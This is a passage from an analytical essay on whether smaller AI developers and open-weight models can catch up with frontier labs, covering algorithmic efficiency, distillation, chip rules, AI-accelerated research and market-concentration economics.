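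Cursor started by adapting someone else's model and has since moved on to pre-training, the opposite direction from Databricks and 01.AI. In June 2026 it was working with SpaceXAI on a model with at least 1.5 trillion parameters, which they pre-trained from scratch on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). The first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, Grok 4.5, came out in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) named access to more computing power as a main benefit of the deal.

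A company that gives up pre-training can run a larger model than it could have afforded to train. Neither Harvey nor Cursor ended up with a small model, and Kimi K3 has about 21 times as many parameters as DBRX.

Other companies are making similar changes. Constantin reports that Decagon, which makes customer service software, sends 80% of customer queries to its own models, and that the medical software company Abridge is building a model on open weights from Nvidia. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on a gateway run by the cloud company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that "most agent work isn't hard". But Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, and large companies still do most of their work with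 closed models.

### Where these models fall short

Small models do worst on questions that require a lot of knowledge, partly because they have fewer parameters to store it in. In Qwen's tests, the dense Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.2 on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 91.3 scored by Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers a much wider range of expert subjects, it scored 30.8 against 40.0 for Opus. A company can make up for some of the missing knowledge by letting the model search documents, as Harvey did, but only if it knows in advance which documents will matter.

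Small models also fall behind larger ones on very hard coding tasks. Qwen described Qwen4-35B-A3B as equal to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an MoE model with 125 billion parameters, but Le Fil IA points out that the smaller model scored 16.1 on FrontierCode-AA 2.0 and the larger one 27.1. The larger model was ahead on five of the eight tests, even though it was several months older.

Post-training doesn't remove the need for a stronger model either. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic benefits from saying so, but Tenet's results on PRBench's hard questions are consistent with the claim.

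A better general model can also make a specialized one obsolete. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, Harvey abandoned an earlier fine-tuned legal model once Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all beat it on Harvey's own benchmark. Each time Harvey moves to a newer base model than Kimi K3, it can reuse its tasks and grading criteria, but it will have to pay for the training again.

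It also depends on someone releasing that newer base. Moonshot can't take back weights people have already downloaded, but it could withhold the next ones or release them on worse terms. Licences for the best open-weight models are already less generous than those for small ones. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that a company selling a coding assistant based on Qwen3.8-Max needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million a year, while Qwen3.8-27B has a standard Apache 2.0 licence with no such limit. When people noticed that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor had access through a commercial partnership with Fireworks.

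Some customers may also object to where a model comes from. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that Harvey now uses a Chinese model for confidential legal work. Harvey can run the weights on its own or a partner's servers so that documents don't have to go to Moonshot, but this doesn't show what Moonshot trained the model to do.

Customers of closed models are in a weaker position because their supplier can cut them off from a model they already use. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, citing past breaches of its terms by Musk's businesses.

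## Can a company that starts behind catch up for less money?

A company can match last year's best model for a small fraction of its original cost. It is much less clear that the company can stay only a few months behind at that price, because those that have may have relied partly on the leaders' own models.

### Getting the same result from less compute

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same level of ability with less training compute, through better methods or better data. Researchers often express it this way:

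effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain

If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ the year before.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate the rate. The simpler one is to pick a benchmark score, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the compute needed fell. Few models qualify, so this method sometimes gives absurd estimates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

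The other way is to fit a formula that links ability, compute and release date across many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this and found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. The formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

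Published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The next table shows what a company would pay to match a $660 million training run (one of the rough cost estimates for GPT-6 Astra) if it waited for methods to improve. The costs also reflect the 49% yearly rise in chip performance per dollar.

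| Time after the original run | Methods improve 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $500 million | $450 million | $340 million |
| 1 year | $220 million | $150 million | $44 million |
| 2 years | $74 million | $33 million | $3 million |

At any of these rates, waiting a year or two saves a company a lot of money, but waiting three months saves only a quarter to a half of the cost. The leaders also benefit from better methods and chips, so by the time a follower reaches its target, they have better models.

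### How much of the progress needs a large budget?

Companies that start behind would gain less from algorithmic progress if the best methods worked only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its improvements to see how much more compute it needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100 times.

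The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that switching to Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. Adopting the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data multiplied it by another 3.7, and smaller improvements brought the combined factor to about 3,360.

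Ho and colleagues had found almost no sign that gains depended on scale. The newer evidence is more direct because it comes from training the two designs side by side. But the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. This is probably right about the past, but it matters less for a company that starts now. Transformers and the Chinchilla balance are public knowledge, so a newcomer can use both from its first day. The study stops at 2023, so it doesn't show whether more recent methods also work best at scale. If they do, a newcomer with few chips would be at a disadvantage, and it might also fail to discover such methods because they would look unimpressive in small trial runs.

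Training data may have improved more than training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Training was 12.0 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, but only 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest.

This helps companies that start behind, since anyone can download these datasets. But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs per run, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also left out synthetic data and work by paid experts. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to the Epoch AI essay, and they don't share the results.

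### What DeepSeek and Moonshot changed

DeepSeek and Moonshot probably save the most by using mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. They also changed how the chips carry out the computation.

DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for V3 with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Its chips can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and they have half as much data to move. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. It also wrote software that sends data between chips while they are calculating, which helped because its H800s exchange data more slowly than H100s do.

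DeepSeek also changed attention, the part of a model that looks back at earlier tokens. A model normally stores a long list of numbers for every token it has read. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of each list instead. This mainly saves memory when the model generates text, which makes it cheaper to serve and also helps in reinforcement learning.

Moonshot changed the optimizer, the procedure that sets how far each parameter moves after each training step. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts every parameter separately. Moonshot used Muon, which adjusts each large matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. In 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Muon was less stable in large models, so for Kimi K2 the company added a step that limits attention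 scores when they grow too large.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) names DeepSeek's attention method and the Muon optimizer as signs that real changes to algorithms were becoming more important, after several years of developers mostly scaling up models and data.

These methods make a given model cheaper to train, but they don't give DeepSeek and Moonshot a lasting advantage, because both companies published them. A leading company that adopts Muon cuts its costs by the same proportion, and it saves more money in total because it spends much more on training.

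### Do diminishing returns bring cheap and expensive models together?

Even if the leaders keep spending more, each extra dollar buys less improvement. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models trained on small, fixed budgets ("meek" models) will therefore approach the performance of the best ones.

They compare two developers who start with the same budget. One never spends more than that, while the other increases its spending every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. After t years, the gap in loss between them is:

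gap = A(mᵗC₀)^(−α) − A((m × i)ᵗC₀)^(−α)

- C₀ is the compute that both can afford at the start.
- m is the yearly growth in what a dollar buys. They assume 1.4 for chips and 2.8 for algorithms, which multiply to about 3.9.
- i is the yearly growth in the leader's spending, about 3.6.
- A and α come from the original Chinchilla results, with α = 0.155.

The table below applies their formula to a starting budget of $1,000.

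| Year | Leader's budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends its rival by more and more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson put year 0 in 2017, so year 10 is 2027. The predicted budget for 2027 is similar to the cost of the most expensive recent runs.

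The gap closes slowly, though. A gap of 0.09 is still larger than the 0.053 reduction in Chinchilla's loss that ten times the compute would bring. The gap also takes the same time to peak whatever the starting budget, so a company that froze its spending at today's frontier level would fall further behind for about three years before it began to catch up, and many startups would run out of money first.

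The argument also depends on two developers learning from the same kind of data and having equally good algorithms. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things not in human text. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

The evidence was mixed. Among models in a fixed price range, the gap to the best model on the MMLU-Pro test narrowed. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap stayed the same or widened.

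*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that this conclusion depends heavily on how performance is measured. Cheap and expensive models provably must converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a maximum, they converge only if the score grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm).

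Both kinds of measure can describe the same two models. This invented example uses Sinha and colleagues' formula, in which a single mistake ruins a task.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, now | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
| Expensive model, now | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Cheap model, later | 0.2% | 98.0% | 350 steps |
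| Expensive model, later | 0.02% | 99.8% | 3,500 steps |

The expensive model's lead on short tasks falls from nearly nine points to less than two, but on long tasks that model goes from doing twice as much as the cheap one to doing ten times as much. A company that sells help with short, routine work can therefore expect cheap models to become good enough, while one that sells agents for long projects may always need the best model available.

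Fogelson and colleagues add that all of this applies only if the leaders' spending keeps growing, which requires revenue to grow too. In the table of budgets above, the leader spends $200 billion on one run by year 15. If spending stops growing before then, followers will find it easier to catch up.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the companies trying to catch up release open-weight models, so the best available measure of their progress is how far those models lag behind the leading ones. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, partly because they measure different things.

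Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models on December 3, but it was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The lag depends heavily on when it is measured, because it is counted from the day a closed model first reached the same score and grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind.

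Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on its capability index since January 2026. It had earlier put the average at three months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, based on METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, and at that rate it grows by a factor of 1.74 in 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and other evidence doesn't show the gap closing.

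The lag also varies by task. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at command-line work, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. But K3 was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on professional tasks graded by experts, which means Fable's work would win about 63% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

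Public benchmarks probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, so the private benchmarks are likely to be a better guide to how models perform on new tasks.

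Old tests can also make a gap seem to disappear. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores models on the benchmarks of their own era. On GPT-4o-era tests, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up by December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. By then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, which needed harder tests. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible.

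These estimates cover only models that the public can use. The leaders have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag is longer. Followers also hold models back, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights.

### How do followers get so close?

Better algorithms don't fully explain how a company can catch up with far less compute. Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55 on its release, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Pre-training K3, the model it was built on, probably took about a fiftieth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. Even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, a fiftyfold saving should take about 20 months, but both models date from 2026.

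Post-training may be part of the answer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of K3, so Moonshot improved the model without paying for a second pre-training run. Moonshot has not disclosed how much compute this took, and it may have been a lot. The index may also not measure some of the larger model's strengths.

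Distillation is another likely explanation, because learning from a finished model costs much less than making the same discoveries independently. In an early example cited in the Epoch AI essay, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are distilling American models more widely, which could make limits on chip sales less effective.

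A developer that depends on distillation would be in trouble if the leaders stopped it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defenses against it. These defenses and new US chip rules are delaying major Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both the defenses and the chip rules as attacks on tactics Chinese developers have long relied on.

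The chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could rent time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad instead of importing them. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that gap to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model is two months behind when it comes out, as K3.1 Pro was, and the company releases nothing in between, its lag would grow from two months to eight over a six-month gap, averaging five. Over a 12-month gap, it would grow to 14 months and average eight.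 With fewer chips, each model would probably also be further behind at release.

Moonshot was short of computing power even before the rule. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced K3 in July, because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. A company that catches up on quality can therefore still lose the revenue it needs for its next model. It may also miss out on user data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using feedback from their users directly in reinforcement learning, which is hard to do for a model that other companies run.

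By Fogelson and colleagues' reasoning, chip limits can keep a rival behind permanently only in abilities where more is always worth having. Where a certain level is good enough, the limits only delay the rival.

### What if the best model does the research?

A leader could also extend its lead by using its best model to build the next one. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

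METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

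If Anthropic were the only company that had sped up, followers would now be much further behind. Suppose a follower starts three months behind and keeps improving at the old rate while the leader goes twice as fast. After a year, it is nine months behind. But between Epoch AI's two estimates, the average lag grew only from three months to four. Followers must have sped up too, or found other ways to keep pace, such as distillation. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, which also suggests that the acceleration is not limited to Anthropic.

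Companies that are behind can also use AI for their own research. They can download K3.1 Pro, and many can pay for Claude. The leader's advantage is therefore only the difference between its best internal model and the models others can get, though this difference would grow if the leader stopped selling its best models.

Chips may be a more lasting advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. If every company can use AI to run its experiments, the number each can run will depend mostly on its compute, and Anthropic has far more compute than Moonshot or Z.ai.

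*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to what a developer's training compute can support. In that case, automated research would do little for a company with few chips, and even the leader would soon have to wait for more chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although it didn't have full access to Anthropic's systems.

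Anthropic also made METR withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. If it's right, the "Meek Models" assumption that everyone shares the same algorithms is becoming less accurate.

### Which finding would decide it?

The most useful evidence would be how the lag changes over the next year or so, now that American developers are blocking distillation and the US government is restricting chips. Private tests and long tasks would show this most clearly, because followers can't prepare for private tests and long tasks have no maximum score.

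If open-weight models stay eight to ten months behind on private tests, their developers' own methods are probably good enough to keep them close at much lower cost. If the lag grows to 18 months or more, the developers were probably depending on the leaders' models or on rented American chips. Restrictions on both arrived at almost the same time, but the chip rule doesn't stop Amazon and Reflection, which are American, from using advanced chips. If those two keep pace while Chinese developers fall behind, the chip rule is the more likely cause.

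Researchers could also test whether methods invented since 2023 save as much compute in small runs as in large ones. A run of 10²³ FLOPs, which is 10,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, costs about $140,000 at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. A university group with a good grant could pay for several. If the savings were similar at every size, a company with a small budget would benefit from new methods as much as Anthropic or OpenAI does, but if they grew with size, every new method would widen the leaders' advantage.

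## Does the cost of training leave the market to a few developers?

The cost of training has so far largely left the frontier to a few developers. Three companies make the leading models, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, earn most of the revenue of AI startups. Many more developers offer models that are a few months behind, which customers can use for much routine work at a fraction of the price.

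### How many firms can a market support?

A developer pays for research and training before it has any customers, and the cost is the same however many customers it gets. Economists call this a fixed cost. When more rivals share a market, each one earns less to cover that cost.

A simple calculation, based on the work of the 19th-century economist Augustin Cournot, shows how many firms can survive. Suppose customers spend S a year, n identical firms sell the same product, and each firm has a fixed cost of F a year. Each firm decides how much to supply and holds some back, because extra supply lowers the price.

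- Each firm's revenue is S/n.
- After paying to serve its customers, each firm keeps a share 1/n of its revenue. With two firms that is half, and with five it is a fifth.
- Each firm therefore has S/n² left to cover its fixed cost.

New firms enter until S/n² has fallen to F. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the resulting number of firms:

n = √(S/F)

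With spending of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion, the market has room for five firms. If spending tripled and the fixed cost stayed the same, it would have room for eight. But if the fixed cost also grew 3.5-fold, as training costs do in a year, the number of firms would come to about 4.6, so the market would have room for only four.

### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

The economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* explains why fixed costs often rise with the size of the market. Technology sets some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest practical factory, but firms choose how much to spend on others, such as advertising or research, to make customers prefer their product. In a larger market, a better product brings in more money, so every firm has reason to spend more on quality. Sutton studied this in 20 food and drink markets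 across six countries. In AI, much of this spending goes on compute.

Ford and Stern worked through an example of Sutton's theory. While the market is small, new firms enter as it grows. Past a certain size, the existing firms start to compete on quality, and the number of firms falls. With their figures, the number peaks at just over three and then declines toward 2.6 as the market keeps growing.

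If the market grows tenfold from the turning point, quality roughly triples and the price rises by only about 10%. At least in this example, competition can reduce the number of firms and still benefit customers.

How many firms remain depends on how fast the cost of quality rises. If it rises with quality to the power γ, then in a very large market the number of firms approaches the solution of:

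n + 1/n = 2 + γ/2

The theory predicts about 3.4 frontier developers if doubling quality costs ten times as much, and about 5.1 if it costs a hundred times as much. Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, in which case the theory predicts a handful of developers rather than one. But "quality" here means what customers will pay for, which can rise much faster than benchmark scores when a model becomes able to finish longer tasks.

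### Where AI departs from the theory

The Cournot calculation assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to supply. If they sold identical products and competed on price, which economists call Bertrand competition, they would undercut each other until the price only just covered the cost of serving customers. Nobody could then recover the fixed cost, so the market would support only one firm. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought AI developers were close to Bertrand competition, because their prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

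Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of its revenue. In the Cournot calculation, a firm could keep the other 85% of its revenue only if it had almost no competitors. Anthropic has several, so its customers probably do not see competing models as interchangeable with Claude, or its rivals have too few chips to take on many more users.

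The theory also assumes that every firm has the same fixed cost, but a developer that aims to match last year's models pays far less than one at the frontier. Some developers, such as Amazon, do not need their models to cover their own costs, and a startup can run at a loss for as long as investors will fund it. The market can therefore hold more developers than the formula suggests, although some may not last.

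### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Local water supply is an example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward a few developers. Training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a developer gains users. One general model can also serve many industries. Early leaders have already secured scarce chips, data and researchers, which makes it harder for others to enter. When two companies train equally good models, each pays for the same work. Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to dominate the frontier, with intense competition among developers of less capable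 models.

OpenAI's clear lead with GPT-4 did not last. Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with better models than the original GPT-4 by September 2024. In blind comparisons, users would have preferred the top developer's model to the fifth-ranked developer's only 57% of the time.

Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk of concentration. Many online platforms competed fiercely and took heavy losses for years before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether AI investment or the market would grow faster. They also warned that the developer with the best internal model could use it to build the next one sooner and pull further ahead. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research makes this more plausible than it was in 2024, though other developers seem to have sped up too.

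Goldstein and Salib reply that followers catch up too quickly for a monopoly to form. If the cost of laying railroad track had halved every eight months, they argue, a competitor could have built a parallel line two years later for an eighth of the original price and charged lower fares. The comparison works well for customers who are happy with last year's model, but less well for those who always want the best one.

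They also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. A training run might cost $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. But this comparison counts only one run. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, about half the revenue it expected for the full year.

Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case against network effects. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a social network does. AI developers can learn from their users' conversations, but Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends more on building good practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Korinek and Vipra also consider network effects much weaker in AI than on social platforms.

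There is also some historical evidence that startups can overtake a richer developer. In 2017 Google had just invented the Transformer and had more money and computing power than any startup, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. This would be harder to repeat today because the largest training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, up from an estimated $40 million for GPT-4.

### Who earns the revenue?

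Anthropic and OpenAI together took in 89% of the revenue of leading AI startups, The Information reported in May 2026 (*Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*). The figure covers 34 startups with combined revenue of about $80 billion a year, and the two companies' share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026).

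Hwang reports that total revenue grew by 112% over those six months. This implies that the combined revenue of the other 32 companies grew by half, from about $5.8 billion a year to $8.8 billion. They still lost market share because OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled their revenue.

The 89% overstates the two companies' share of the whole market. Hwang notes that the data leave out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, and Google makes one of the three leading models. The startups' revenue also includes money that some of them pass on to other companies. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, OpenAI must give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google. Some revenue is probably counted twice, since a startup that sells a coding tool and the developer that supplies its model both record a sale.

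These figures allow a rough test of the Cournot formula. Kahn puts Anthropic's research costs at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $19 billion a year. If each firm had costs at that level, a market with $80 billion in spending would have room for about two firms. Including Google's sales would raise the number slightly. The result is close to the actual number of firms, but partly by luck, because many of the assumptions don't hold.

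Chinese developers earn much less than the American leaders. In 2025, the combined annualized revenue of Z.ai and MiniMax was less than 3% of Anthropic's.

### Whose models do people use?

Open-weight models have a much larger share of usage than of revenue. On Vercel's gateway for software developers, they handled 56% of tokens in August 2026 but received 14% of estimated spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much on average.

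The open-weight share was only 36% in July. A rise of 20 points in one month suggests customers on the gateway can switch easily, although a few very large customers could account for much of the rise.

The same trend appears on OpenRouter, a similar service. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests there in August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

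Both services count only the traffic that customers send through them. They miss people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that have their own contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. They also miss open-weight models that companies run on their own machines. Since large companies still rely mainly on closed models, the services' figures probably make open-weight models look more popular than they are.

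### Who has the computing power?

Computing power is less concentrated than startup revenue. The next table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column compares them with Epoch AI's rough estimate of the total operating worldwide, 16 million H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
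|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

The world total depends on how long new chips take to install. If they take six months instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half. The table leaves out Chinese developers and the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI thinks those chips would add roughly 25% to each company's figure.

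The distribution has also changed since. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, which alone would have raised Anthropic's total to about 1.5 million and halved SpaceX's.

OpenAI and Anthropic could soon use a much larger share of the world's computing power. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. If they started with 20% of the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

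### The cloud companies behind the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Meta owns about a tenth. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect control over assets like computing power to concentrate the market. A rival that can copy a training method still needs chips to run it.

The main cloud suppliers to AI developers are also their investors and competitors. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in cloud purchases. At least $389.9 billion of that, or 82%, will go to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which train their own models.

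Such ties can harm competition. A supplier could give its own models priority when chips are scarce, or learn a rival's plans from the rival's orders for computing. An exclusive contract could keep a developer from seeking a better price elsewhere. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI while building competing models.

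But the same ties help new developers challenge Google. Goldstein and Salib point out that Microsoft's money helped OpenAI compete with a much larger company, and that no big technology company owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright. Without such investors, Google might have been the only company that could afford to train frontier models.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, as coalitions that use investors' money to win business customers. If more compute keeps producing better models, the coalitions' computing capacity could give them a lasting lead. In January 2026 Kshirsagar and Chen considered this increasingly implausible because models seemed to be reaching a plateau, but models have improved quickly since. In another case the paper describes, progress stalls but customers find it hard to leave, so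 the coalitions could keep them even when better alternatives appeared.

### What have competition authorities done?

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a say in their decisions. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

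The FTC staff worried that these deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and for the developers to change suppliers. They also worried that the cloud companies could see sensitive information that their competitors could not. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Korinek and Vipra report that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority identified similar risks in 2024. Companies that control chips or data might restrict access to them, established firms might use their position in other markets to influence this one, and partnerships might extend the power of dominant companies.

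The CMA also examined individual deals and did not block any of the main ones:

- **Microsoft and Inflection:** in September 2024 it decided that hiring Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but cleared it because it was unlikely to reduce competition much.
- **Amazon and Anthropic:** it found the same month that the partnership was too small in the UK to fall under its merger rules.
- **Google and Anthropic:** in November 2024 it found that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic for the deal to count as a merger.
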